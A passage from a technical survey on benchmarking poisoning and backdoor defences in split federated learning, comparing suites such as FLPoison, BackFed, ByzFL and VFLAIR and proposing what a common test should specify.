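SplitFed could be used by a few hospitals or across thousands of wearable heart monitors. Assuming that 20% of clients are malicious is a reasonable test for the hospitals but a worst case for the monitors, and a paper should label it as one.

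### The six pitfalls in SplitFed papers

The table shows whether HealSplit, by Xie and Lyu, and TOFD, by Xie and colleagues, avoid the audit's six pitfalls. "Partly" means a paper avoids the pitfall in some experiments but not in its main comparison or in most of its attacks.

| Pitfall | HealSplit | TOFD |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically robust datasets | Partly present: four datasets, but the main comparison uses only MNIST | Absent: five datasets, with several attacks on each |
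| Homogeneous client data | Partly present: two non-IID tests, but the main comparison uses IID data | Absent: Dirichlet data at several levels of unevenness |
| Slow-converging algorithms | Absent: FedAvg with one local epoch per round | Not reported: the settings omit the number of local steps |
| Limited settings | Present: 10 clients by default, all taking part in every round | Present: 64 or 100 clients, at least 5% of them malicious |
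| Naive attacks | Partly present: one adaptive attack, but no stated rule for choosing the other perturbations | Partly present, for the same reasons |
| Unfair metrics | Present: no accuracy for separate clients or classes | Present: no accuracy for separate clients or classes |

MNIST was not "intrinsically robust" in every experiment, because in both papers input poisoning reduced the accuracy of undefended averaging to the level of random guessing. The accuracy lost without a defence is therefore a better guide to whether a test is too easy than the choice of dataset.

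TOFD avoids the data pitfall more fully than HealSplit, but its main non-IID comparison uses a Dirichlet parameter of 1, while the audit used 0.1 to 0.5. Lower values mean more uneven data. Xie and colleagues also tested values down to 0.1, though not for every attack and defence.

Both papers could easily fix the metrics pitfall by reporting accuracy for each client, since they already define a separate test set for each one. These results would be especially useful for TOFD, which is designed to protect honest clients with unusual data. Readers currently cannot tell whether those clients benefit.

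*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani, 2025) proposed BSFL, which replaces the central fed server with a blockchain. A committee of participants evaluates the updates and excludes harmful ones. Sokhankhosh and colleagues tested BSFL with 33% of 9 participants malicious and with 47% of 36. Both shares are higher than the usual 20%, but the design gives a reason to test them, because malicious participants on the committee could also vote dishonestly. They report that BSFL increased resilience to data poisoning by 62.7%, a relative figure that cannot be compared with a drop in percentage points.

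*Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) presents a defence for split learning in which clients take turns, so its results do not apply directly to SplitFed. To tolerate N malicious clients, the server divides all clients into N + 1 clusters, so at least one cluster contains only honest clients. It trains a model with each cluster and keeps the model with the lowest loss on a shared dataset.

The more attackers this defence is set up to tolerate, the more clients' work it discards, even when nobody attacks. With 100 clients and one possible attacker, the server forms two clusters and keeps the work of 50 clients in each round. With 19 possible attackers, it forms 20 clusters and keeps the work of five. Park and colleagues assume IID data, so any five clients have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole group. With non-IID data, five clients might have no examples of some classes. Their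 improved version trains the chosen cluster repeatedly to make up for the lost updates, but this doesn't add examples of the missing classes.

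## Existing benchmarks and what they leave out

A benchmark can avoid several of these pitfalls by running many defences with the same code, data and attacks. Researchers have built a number of such benchmarks for federated learning, and one for vertical federated learning, in which the parties exchange intermediate outputs much as SplitFed clients do. None of the benchmarks described below includes SplitFed, but they contain many attacks and aggregation rules that a SplitFed test could reuse. Their results sometimes disagree, even for the same network and dataset.

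### Defences that stop only one kind of poisoning

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a suite called FLPoison and used it to test 17 defences against 15 attacks. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", and the 2026 review of distributed backdoors mentioned earlier has the same title.) They tested every pair on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks are model poisoning attacks, in which clients send false updates, mostly to lower accuracy. The other seven poison the training data, sometimes manipulating updates as well, to cause particular errors.

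FLPoison implements three training algorithms: FedSGD, FedAvg and FedOpt. In FedOpt, the server averages the changes that clients made to the model and multiplies the result by its own learning rate. Zhang and colleagues tested only FedSGD and FedOpt, but this leaves out little. They set the server's learning rate to 1, and with plain averaging FedOpt then gives

w + (1/n) Σₖ (wₖ − w) = (1/n) Σₖ wₖ

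which is FedAvg with equal weights.

The table shows seven of the defences and plain averaging. Each figure is an average over both algorithms and both ways of dividing the data. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST, accuracy under model poisoning | MNIST, success of data poisoning | CIFAR-10, accuracy under model poisoning | CIFAR-10, success of data poisoning |
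|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 32.5% | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 53.2% | 69.8% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% | 67.4% | 17.9% |

Norm-bounding on MNIST is the clearest example of a defence that worked against only one kind of poisoning. It raised accuracy under model poisoning by 15.5 points but left data poisoning almost as successful as before. The median did much the same on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Krum cut the success of data poisoning by more than half but was less accurate than plain averaging under model poisoning.

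A likely reason is that a client planting a backdoor trains mostly on correct data, poisoning 20 of every 64 images in these experiments. Its update therefore differs only slightly from an honest one, and neither taking a median nor limiting the update's length removes that difference. Krum compares whole updates and can reject the client entirely.

Of the seven defences, FLTrust was the best against data poisoning on MNIST but among the weaker ones on CIFAR-10, while DnC did badly on MNIST and well on CIFAR-10. Only FLAME did reasonably well in all four columns. It groups updates by direction, removes outliers, shortens long updates and adds noise.

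### How the FLPoison settings affect its conclusions

Zhang and colleagues conclude that model poisoning does more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt, because the FedSGD server aggregates after every step and small deviations accumulate. But 24 of 50 clients (48%) were malicious in the FedSGD runs, compared with 4 of 20 (20%) in the FedOpt runs, and that difference could explain the result by itself. In a separate test on MNIST, raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% lowered accuracy by 15% to 35%, depending on the attack.

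The higher share is also just outside the range in which Krum has a guarantee. The proof requires 2f + 2 to be less than the number of clients, and with 24 attackers both are 50. This matters for Multi-Krum on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, where accuracy under model poisoning was 46.0% in the FedSGD runs and 71.5% in the FedOpt runs, while the success of data poisoning stayed below 9% in both. Multi-Krum therefore stopped both kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10 when a fifth of the clients were malicious. On MNIST, however, it did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning even at that share, so the settings alone don't explain why it stops one kind of poisoning and not the other.

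The strength of the ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") attack also changed with the number of clients. ALIE shifts every weight by z standard deviations of the honest updates, and a formula sets z from the numbers of honest and malicious clients. The formula gives about 1.43 for 24 attackers among 50 clients and 0.16 for 4 among 20. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over all 17 defences was 71.2% without an attack, 70.1% under ALIE and 50.3% under random Gaussian noise, a much cruder attack. These results don't show that noise is more dangerous in general, because ALIE was poorly tuned and an attack can lower the average a lot by breaking only the weak defences. Zhang and colleagues accept that z needs tuning by hand.

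For data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and attack success into one score:

robustness = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success rate

The best possible score is 2, and only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. A model with full accuracy and a backdoor that always works scores 1. A useless ten-class model that gives every image the same label scores about 1.1, as long as that label isn't the attacker's target. Accuracy and backdoor success are more informative when reported separately.

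FLPoison measures the time each defence takes, which SplitFed papers could easily do too. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which examines each client's model in detail, took 1.7 million times as long. Averaging is so fast that a defence can take many times as long and still be practical, but one that takes more than a million times as long is hard to justify in every round.

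Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of random seeds or any error bars, so small differences in the table, such as 9.0% against 8.6%, should be ignored.

### What a single run can support

If Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 2,040 settings only once, comparisons between individual settings would be unreliable. Suppose repeated runs of the same setting had a standard deviation of two points. The difference between two settings would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a three-point lead could easily be due to chance. Some results vary more than the two points assumed here, as Krum's did under weight poisoning in the HealSplit paper.

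Averages over many settings are more reliable. Each figure for model poisoning in the table above covers 32 settings (eight attacks, two algorithms and two ways of dividing the data), and averaging over them would reduce an error of 2.8 points to 0.5 if the errors were independent. They might not be if every run used the same seed, because a seed that decides which clients are malicious or how the data are divided could favour the same method in many settings. Single runs can therefore support a claim that one method beats another by a wide margin in almost every setting, but not a close ranking or an estimate of how often a defence that usually works will fail.

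### Why two benchmarks disagree about FLAME

Zhang and colleagues rank FLAME as the best defence against data poisoning, but in *BackFed* a backdoor attack succeeded more often with FLAME than with plain averaging. With a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger, the success rates were 84.2% and 58.2%. The results differ even though both studies train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, divide the data in a similarly uneven way and poison 20 of every 64 images.

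The detection rates in *BackFed* suggest how a defence can strengthen an attack. FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of updates removed at random would have been malicious. FLAME removed mostly honest clients' updates and did worse than random removal, so it increased the attackers' share of the average.

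In FLPoison, every client takes part in every round and training starts from scratch, whereas in *BackFed* the server samples clients and the attack begins only after the model has converged. Like FLPoison, *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) uses full participation by default. In its tests of ordinary federated learning, FLAME was among the defences that held the backdoor's success to between 16% and 21%. FLAME may therefore need updates from most of the clients at once. This remains a guess because none of the three benchmarks changes participation alone, but it would be easy to test.

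Bouchiha and colleagues mainly study decentralised federated learning, in which there is no server and each client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. They found that defences designed for this setting and defences adapted from ordinary federated learning both failed when as few as 15% of clients were malicious. Because every client ends up with a different model, they report the lowest accuracy and the highest attack success among honest clients, as well as average accuracy. The lowest accuracy would be worth reporting for SplitFed too.

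### Attack schedules, triggers and faulty code

How defences rank can also depend on when attackers act. *BackFed* compares a repeated attack, in which malicious clients poison the model whenever the server selects them, with a single attack, in which they all take part in one round and scale up their updates. The table gives the success rate of a fixed-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Repeated attack | Single scaled-up attack |
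|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm-bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Krum was the best of these defences against the repeated attack and the worst against the single one. Krum chooses an update that has close neighbours, so it can choose one of the single attack's scaled-up updates, which are far from the honest ones but close to each other. The trimmed mean did the reverse, because it removes extreme values but not the small shifts of the repeated attack.

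A backdoor's success rate during an attack is also a poor predictor of how long the backdoor lasts. Under the repeated attack, the success rate was nearly the same with plain averaging as with the median. After the attack stopped, it stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging and for six with the median.

Two of the attacks in *BackFed*, A3FL and IBA, compute a trigger that exploits features the model has already learned. Their success rates reached 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. That part of the effect is evasion, which no aggregation rule can prevent. When *BackFed* gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates, the rule caught 81.8% of those sent by IBA's attackers, yet the trigger still worked every time. Without that trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model, a reader can't tell how much of this is a failure of the defence.

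*BackFed* also found that dividing a trigger among several clients made a weaker attack than having each client use the whole trigger. Under plain averaging, the divided trigger had a success rate of 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for the whole trigger. *BackFed* attributes this to random sampling, because the attackers rarely take part in the same round. That can't be the whole explanation, because all attackers take part in every round in FLPoison, and the divided trigger still averaged 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.2% for the whole trigger.

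Papers disagree partly because of errors in their code. *BackFed* reports that most published attacks add the trigger after normalising the image, whereas a real trigger would be in the image from the start. Correcting an error in A3FL made that attack significantly weaker. The original evaluation of Neurotoxin, an attack meant to plant longer-lasting backdoors, used the same poisoned data for training and testing. A benchmark that copied such code would reproduce the errors for every defence it tested.

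### Suites for untargeted attacks

*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) covers only untargeted attacks. It tests six aggregation rules against six attacks on three datasets, in about 1,500 trials, and concludes that earlier studies may have overrated their defences. The results depended on how the data differed between clients, on noise added for privacy, and on momentum, in which each training step carries over part of the previous ones.

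Every client in *Blades* takes part in every round. Li and colleagues chose this because a random sample could contain a malicious majority, which the aggregation rules are not designed to handle. This isolates the quality of the rule, but a real system that samples clients would still face rounds with a malicious majority.

*Blades* also compares itself with two other suites. AggregaThor, from 2019, supports only FedSGD, while FedMLSecurity concentrates on FedAvg and its relatives. According to the paper, neither makes it easy to search for good settings, so an attack or defence may do badly only because nobody tuned it.

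*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this search. The library's version of ALIE tries a range of strengths and keeps the one that moves the aggregation rule's output farthest from the honest mean. The library also tunes inner product manipulation this way, which is one of the attacks Wan and colleagues tried on SplitFed. Each rule therefore faces an attack tuned against it, which would have helped with the weak ALIE results in FLPoison. The criterion is incomplete for SplitFed because it would measure the shift in one half of the model but not how well the two halves still work together.

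The aggregation rules in *ByzFL* also work outside its training software, on any list of vectors. In one of its examples, three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for the first coordinate, and the attacker sends −4, the negative of their mean. The trimmed mean discards −4 and 7 and returns 2.5 instead of the honest mean of 4. A SplitFed researcher could use the same function to aggregate the clients' weights at the fed server and, in SFLV1, the server-side updates at the main server.

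González and colleagues score a defence by taking the highest test accuracy reached during training under each attack, then reporting the lowest of these values. Reporting the worst case is sensible, but using the highest accuracy can hide a later collapse. Suppose accuracy reaches 85% under one attack before falling to 10%, and stays at 70% under another. The score is 70%, although the first attack left the model useless. Using the average accuracy over the last rounds of each attack instead would give a score of 10%.

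Another suite, TFLlib, adds differences between clients by giving some simulated ones less computing power and poorer connections (*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*). Those clients train for fewer steps, and the server is more likely to reject their updates. SplitFed is meant for weak devices, so a defence that mistakes slow clients for malicious ones would be a serious problem.

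### What SplitFed could take from VFLAIR

*VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is a library and benchmark for vertical federated learning. Each party runs its own model on its data and sends the output to the one party that has the labels. That party combines the outputs, computes the loss and sends each party the gradient for its output. The outputs correspond to the smashed data in SplitFed, and the party with the labels corresponds to the main server.

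Unlike vertical federated learning, SplitFed has many clients running copies of the same layers on similar data, so a server can compare them and leave one out. In vertical federated learning, each party holds different information about the same people, and the attack experiments in *VFLAIR* mainly involve two parties. A defence therefore has no majority to compare a party against and no matching updates to aggregate.

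*VFLAIR* has 11 attacks and eight defences, but most of them concern privacy. Only three of the attacks are designed to make the model err. The table lists what could be useful in a test of SplitFed poisoning, assuming clients upload their labels.

| Part of *VFLAIR* | Could it be reused? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six attacks that infer labels | No | The clients already have their labels |
| Two attacks that reconstruct inputs | Only in a privacy test | They recover data and do not corrupt the model |
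| Backdoor that swaps one example's output for another's | Not needed | A SplitFed client can simply upload the label it wants |
| Noise added to examples, or outputs set to zero | After changes | The scoring compares altered and unaltered inputs, not two trained models |
| Noise in the returned gradients, or removal of small ones | Yes | The main server also returns gradients |
| Penalties that limit the information in the outputs | In part | A malicious client could skip any step that runs on its device |
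| Two methods that disguise the labels | No | They hide labels from parties that do not have them |

One of the two reconstruction attacks comes from a paper on split federated learning, a closely related field. The defences that alter returned gradients might also hinder smash poisoning, because the attack's direction depends on those gradients. Nobody has tested this in *VFLAIR*, and the altered gradients would also slow training for honest clients.

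The main text of *VFLAIR* lists the noise and zero-output attacks as acting only after training, but an appendix places them in the training process. A SplitFed version would have to corrupt the smashed data during training, then measure accuracy on clean inputs once training ends.

Zou and colleagues score each defence by its distance from an ideal one that stops the attack completely and costs no accuracy:

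score = 1 / (1 + √((1 − β)A² + β(M − M*)²))

A is the success of the attack, M is the model's accuracy with the defence, M* is its accuracy without the defence, and β sets how much accuracy matters. They use β = 0.5. With the unattacked accuracy of 69.3% as M*, the undefended system scores 0.70 and SafeSplit scores 0.96 against Rieger and colleagues' semantic backdoor on CIFAR-10.

This score uses a fixed reference for accuracy, so a defence can't gain an advantage by starting from a low accuracy. But the scale is easy to misread, because with β = 0.5 the score can't fall below 0.5, and a defence still gets 0.59 when a backdoor always works without affecting accuracy. The formula squares the difference in accuracy, so it penalises a defence that improves accuracy as much as one that reduces it by the same amount. Untargeted poisoning succeeds by reducing accuracy, so the formula would count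 the same damage twice.

Zou and colleagues combine scores in a more useful way, averaging scores within each attack type before averaging across types. Six label-inference attacks then count no more than one targeted backdoor. This grouping would reduce an effect seen in the TOFD paper's results, where HealSplit's rank depended on how many attacks involved labels. An average across types can still hide a complete failure against one type.

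Zou and colleagues also ran every experiment with five random seeds and report means and standard deviations. However, they did not test every defence against every attack, so several defences have no overall score. If a method was meant only to protect labels, for example, they did not test it against attacks on inputs.

### Coverage

All six teams in the table have published their code. A dash marks an unknown number of repeated runs.

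| Suite | Points of attack | Cut layer | Attacks adapted to the defence | Repeated runs | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLPoison, by Zhang and colleagues | Inputs, labels, whole-model updates | None | One, designed against Krum | None reported | Accuracy, attack success, time |
| *BackFed* | Inputs, labels, whole-model updates | None | No; some triggers adapt to the model | Single figures without a spread | Attack success, its peak and duration, detection, clean accuracy |
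| *BackDFL*, by Bouchiha and colleagues | Inputs, labels, whole-model updates | None | The attacker knows the aggregation rule | – | Average and lowest accuracy, highest attack success, duration |
| *Blades*, by Li and colleagues | Labels, whole-model updates | None | Users can search over attack strengths | – | Accuracy |
| *ByzFL*, by González and colleagues | Labels, whole-model updates | None | Two, tuned to each aggregation rule | – | Accuracy in the worst case |
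| *VFLAIR*, by Zou and colleagues | Inputs, intermediate outputs | Zero or one trainable layer after the cut | No | Five seeds | Accuracy, attack success, combined score, communication |

The federated suites cover three of the four places where a SplitFed client can attack, and *VFLAIR* covers the fourth, the smashed data. No suite in the table covers all four in one system, so none can run MISA, which poisons smashed data and client-side weights together, or the hybrid attacks that Wu and colleagues tested.

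Existing benchmarks almost entirely leave out the cut layer. *VFLAIR* compares a label-holding party that only adds up the outputs with one that also trains a single layer, and finds the second less vulnerable. This comparison can't show what happens when the server holds most of the network, as it does in SplitFed with an early cut.

The federated suites also assume a single server that receives whole models and applies one rule to them. Adding SplitFed to FLPoison or ByzFL could reuse the formulas for Krum or the median, but would require adding a second server, supporting both SFLV1 and SFLV2, and deciding whether the two servers may select different clients. The suites also have no step at which defences such as HealSplit and TOFD could inspect smashed data before the main server trains on it.

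Software for split learning might be an easier starting point for a SplitFed benchmark, because it already has to divide a network and pass outputs and gradients across the cut, which the federated suites do not do. Zou and colleagues mention one example, SLPerf, a 2023 benchmark that compares several forms of split learning. *ByzFL* could then supply the attacks and aggregation rules, which need only a list of vectors as input.

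## What a common test for split and federated learning would have to specify

In the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that results from papers on attacks against machine learning are "routinely incomparable" because the papers use different assumptions and methods. They call for standard benchmarks but do not design one for SplitFed.

A common test for SplitFed and federated learning would need at least the items below. The last column shows what researchers have already recommended or practised and what is only inferred from their results.

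| What to specify | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A threat-model sheet | Attackers with different access pass for the same attacker | Categories from Vassilev and colleagues; the line for smashed data is an inference |
| The SplitFed variant and at least three cuts | One early cut makes all of SplitFed look safe | Inference from Khan and colleagues' results |
| Client numbers, sampling and division of data | "Non-IID" hides large differences in difficulty | Recommended in *Decoding FL Defenses*; the exact settings are an inference |
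| Each attack's effect on undefended averaging | A defence gets credit for stopping a harmless attack | Inference from the HealSplit and TOFD results |
| Equal tuning budgets | A tuned new defence beats neglected old ones | Inference |
| Clean accuracy for every defence | A poor model looks robust because it has little to lose | Cao and colleagues' standard |
| Several seeds, with intervals | Chance decides the ranking | Zou and colleagues ran five seeds; the intervals are an inference |
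| Compute cost | The winner is too slow to use | Recommended in *Decoding FL Defenses* |
| Confusion matrices | Nobody can check one metric against another | Inference from Zahir Ismail and Shukla's results |
| Information used and place of each rule | Extra information passes for a better method | Inference |
| An adaptive attack on each defence | Designers fit defences to a known list of attacks | Recommended by Vassilev and colleagues and in *Decoding FL Defenses* |

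### The threat-model sheet

Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, capability and knowledge. Most poisoning by clients involves one of two capabilities they list. Control of the training data lets an attacker insert or change examples, and control of the model includes sending malicious updates. A third capability, the label limit, is whether the attacker can change labels. Neither definition of control mentions the intermediate outputs that clients send to the server, known as smashed data, so a SplitFed test needs to specify separately whether the attacker can change them.

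Their labels for knowledge are too broad for this purpose. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data; a black-box attacker knows almost nothing; and every attacker in between is grey-box. *SoK*, the study behind the FLPoison benchmark, instead records five kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of the honest updates and knowledge of the defence. The example below compares the attacks on SplitFed by Khan and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues on those two kinds.

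| | Khan and colleagues | MISA |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Availability | Availability |
| Malicious clients on CIFAR-10 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Changes client-side weights | Yes | Yes |
| Changes smashed data | No | Yes |
| Changes labels | No | No |
| Knows honest clients' updates | Yes | Yes, for client-side weights |
| Knows the aggregation rule | Yes | No |

The sheet should also state when the attack starts and stops and, for label flipping, what share of the source class the attacker holds. It could cite NIST's codes, which distinguish model poisoning that attacks availability (NISTAML.011) from model poisoning that attacks integrity (NISTAML.026). Any citation of a code should include the document's version, because since June 2025 NIST's web page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has listed an error on the page where the document's index of codes begins.

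### Variant, cuts and clients

The three cuts should be an early one, a middle one and the end of the network, where SplitFed becomes federated learning. Testing only the early cut and the federated end would not show where between them the risk rises. In Khan and colleagues' tests of VGG11, most of the extra damage appeared by the second cut.

"First cut" means different things in different networks, so each result should include the share of the model's weights that clients hold and the number of values in the smashed data for one example.

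The federated end also provides two easy tests of the code. With plain averaging and the same optimiser, seeds and local steps, SFLV1 should match a separate implementation of federated averaging. Moving the cut should make no difference to an attack that only flips labels. If either test fails, there is a bug or an undocumented change in the settings.

The test should use more than one number of clients. A group of 10, tested with one malicious member and then with two, can represent hospitals, while thousands of clients, of whom the server samples a few each round, can represent wearable devices. Sampling can also by chance select a group in which at least half the clients are malicious. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10, this happens in about 2.5% of rounds, or about five rounds in 200. Most aggregation rules offer no guarantee in such a round, so the test should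 record how many attackers took part in each round.

CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and the heartbeat recordings would be suitable datasets. The heartbeat recordings add uneven classes and a medical use. Each dataset needs an IID and a non-IID version. For FEMNIST, the non-IID version is the natural split, with one writer per client. For the other two, the tester should report the Dirichlet parameter and publish which examples went to which client.

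### Checking the attacks and tuning the defences

Testers should first run every attack against plain averaging. An attack passes if it lowers accuracy, or raises a backdoor's success rate, by clearly more than the variation between repeated runs. If it fails, testers should strengthen it and try again.

An attack that does little harm to an undefended system can be worth keeping in the test, because it can show that a defence makes matters worse. In the MNIST tests by Xie and colleagues with evenly distributed data, poisoning the smashed data did little harm to plain averaging, but accuracy with the FLTrust defence fell from 95.94% to 30.09%.

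A fair test also has to tune the settings of each defence. In *SoK*, FoolsGold, which looks for clients with suspiciously similar updates, has no CIFAR-10 results because the settings used for other data caused errors. Some other defences needed a lower learning rate on non-IID data. Published settings do not always work either. *Decoding FL Defenses* could not reproduce FedRecover's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the original paper's learning rate, and used one ten times higher.

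A simple rule would allow 20 trial runs per dataset for each of ten defences, counting plain averaging as one, for a total of 600 runs across three datasets. The trials should use different seeds from the final test and at least some different attacks, or the defences will be tuned to the test itself. Attackers should also get a fixed number of trial runs, since an attack with a badly chosen strength makes every defence look better than it is.

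### Accuracy with and without an attack

Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting robustness against accuracy instead of judging either alone. A method is Pareto inefficient if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The table applies this test to six methods from the non-IID MNIST results of Xie and colleagues. Clean accuracy is again the sum of the two measures Xie and colleagues report, and the worst case is the worst result across all seven attacks.

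| Method | Clean accuracy | Worst case | Pareto inefficient among these six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 95.18% | 10.03% | No |
| Plain averaging | 93.63% | 10.29% | No |
| HealSplit | 93.28% | 36.14% | No |
| TOFD | 92.48% | 80.48% | No |
| Median | 91.52% | 64.21% | Yes, TOFD is better on both |
| Krum | 88.21% | 64.61% | Yes, TOFD is better on both |

The plot does not show which of the first four methods is best. Switching from plain averaging to TOFD lowers clean accuracy by about one point and raises worst-case accuracy by 70, which most operators would accept if they expected any attack. The trimmed mean is among the efficient methods only because of a 1.55-point lead in clean accuracy, which could be due to chance, as these figures have no confidence intervals.

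### Seeds, costs and confusion matrices

With five seeds, a 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± 2.78 × s / √5

where s is the standard deviation between runs. This comes to about 1.24s on either side. Three seeds would give 2.48s, so two more runs halve the interval.

The ablation study by Xie and colleagues, the only place they report spreads, shows why the number of runs matters. TOFD reached 85.81 ± 0.8% on evenly distributed MNIST, and 84.39 ± 0.9% without its decoupling term. If those spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the term adds 1.42 ± 1.24 points (95% confidence interval), which is just distinguishable from zero. With only three runs, the interval would widen to ± 1.93 points and include zero.

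A new seed should change the initial weights, the division of the data, the choice of malicious clients and the order in which the server handles clients. Testers should run every defence with the same five seeds, so that they can compare defences seed by seed and an unlucky division of the data affects all of them.

The test should report the computation time a defence adds separately for the clients and for each server, because SplitFed is designed to reduce the work done by weak devices. An extra minute may be harmless on the main server but may make the defence unusable on a heart monitor. The same table should include storage and communication.

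A confusion matrix counts how many examples of each class the model assigned to each label. Accuracy, recall, the F-score and the success rate of label flipping all follow from it, so readers could find mismatches like those in Zahir Ismail and Shukla's results, or calculate a metric that the tester left out. Backdoor tests need a second matrix for images with the trigger. A matrix has 100 numbers for CIFAR-10, 3,844 for FEMNIST and 25 for the heartbeats, so the files are small, and one matrix for each of 7,200 runs comes to fewer than ten million numbers. The matrices do not show each client's accuracy, so the release should also include it, as *Decoding FL Defenses* recommends.

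### Where a federated rule runs in SplitFed

"Krum in SplitFed" can mean several different defences, because SplitFed has two servers that could apply the rule.

| Where the rule runs | Available in | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fed server only | SFLV1 and SFLV2 | False labels and smashed data reach the server-side model unfiltered |
| Main server only | SFLV1 | One malicious client can control the average of the client-side weights |
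| Both servers, separately | SFLV1 | The servers may accept different clients |
| Both servers, jointly | SFLV1 | An attack on the smaller half may go unnoticed |

A defence rule that runs only at the fed server might filter 1% of the weights when the model is cut early, and all of them when clients hold the whole model, as in federated learning. A study that varied the cut without stating where the defence ran would confuse a change in how much of the model the attacker can alter with a change in how much the defence can filter. Xie and colleagues compare TOFD with several federated rules but do not specify where those rules ran.

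For the median and the trimmed mean, running the rule separately at both servers in SFLV1 is the same as running it on the whole model, because these rules treat each weight on its own. Krum compares whole updates, so separate runs can give a different result. But the two servers could reproduce the federated version without showing each other any weights, because squared distances add up across the two halves:

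‖u − v‖² = ‖u_c − v_c‖² + ‖u_s − v_s‖²

Here u and v are two clients' updates, and c and s mark the client-side and server-side halves. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs. The fed server could send its 4,950 distances to the main server, which could add its own and run Krum on the totals. The same approach works for norm-bounding, FLTrust and DnC because they need only lengths and inner products, which also add up across the halves. Sharing these values still reveals information such as which clients have similar data.

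A joint rule can miss an attacker that separate rules would catch. Suppose honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each weight, and each client holds ten thousand weights while the main server holds ten million. The squared distance between two honest clients is then about 1 in the client-side half and 1,000 in the server-side half. An attacker whose client-side half lies at a squared distance of 20 from the others stands out at the fed server. In the joint total, its distance is 1,020, compared with 1,001 between honest clients, and ordinary variation could hide that 2% difference. Dividing each half's distances by their median before adding them would avoid this, but the result would no longer be the original Krum.

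No experiment has compared these placements. The fairest approach for now is to treat placement as another setting to be tuned within each defence's tuning budget, and to report the placement used.

### One ranking or several

Defences also differ in the data they need. The median needs only updates, HealSplit and TOFD need smashed data and labels, and FLTrust needs clean data that the server can trust. *Decoding FL Defenses* sorts federated defences by whether the server has a small dataset of its own and whether it can access full updates or only a summary of them. Its case studies use three defences that need no such dataset, because a real server might not have one.

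A single ranking is easy to read and suits an operator who has every kind of information available, since that operator should use clean data if they make a defence better. But the ranking cannot show whether a defence did well because of its method or because of the information it used. In *SoK*, FLTrust was the only one of the 17 defences to average about 80% accuracy under model poisoning on non-IID MNIST and CIFAR-10 data, while DnC and norm-bounding averaged about 66%. FLTrust was also the only one that relied on trusted data at the server, so its first place is of little use to an operator without such data.

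Separate tracks solve this but can leave too few defences in each track to compare. Four kinds of information, each either used or not, give 16 possible tracks. With ten defences, many tracks would be empty and others would contain only one defence.

Three nested tracks would be a workable compromise.

| Track | Information a defence may use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate servers | What each server receives under the normal protocol | Median, Krum run separately, HealSplit, TOFD |
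| Cooperating servers | The same, plus messages between the servers about clients | Krum run jointly, a version of SafeSplit that excludes a client at both servers |
| Trusted data | The same, plus a small clean dataset and a trusted client | FLTrust |

Each track sets an upper limit on the information a defence may use, so a defence that needs less can also compete in tracks that allow more. The median would appear in all three. The trusted-data track would therefore rank every defence, and the other two would show the same results with some rows removed. This needs no extra runs and makes it easy to see whether additional information helps. It may not help, since in the tests by Xie and colleagues, FLTrust scored 11.01% under input poisoning on evenly distributed data, while the median scored 88.85%.

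The trusted-data track needs its own baseline, a model trained only on the trusted data. If that model is nearly as accurate as FLTrust is under attack, the operator could train without the clients.

Smaller differences fit better in notes beside each result than in further tracks. The notes should record whether a defence needs labels, a store of past updates, or to know the number of attackers. An operator of U-shaped SplitFed, where labels stay with the clients, could then rule out HealSplit and TOFD because both need labels.

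### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

One objection to a common test is that designers will fit their defences to it. Once they know which attacks it includes, they can build a defence that scores well by recognising only those attacks. Scores would then rise every year without real systems becoming safer.

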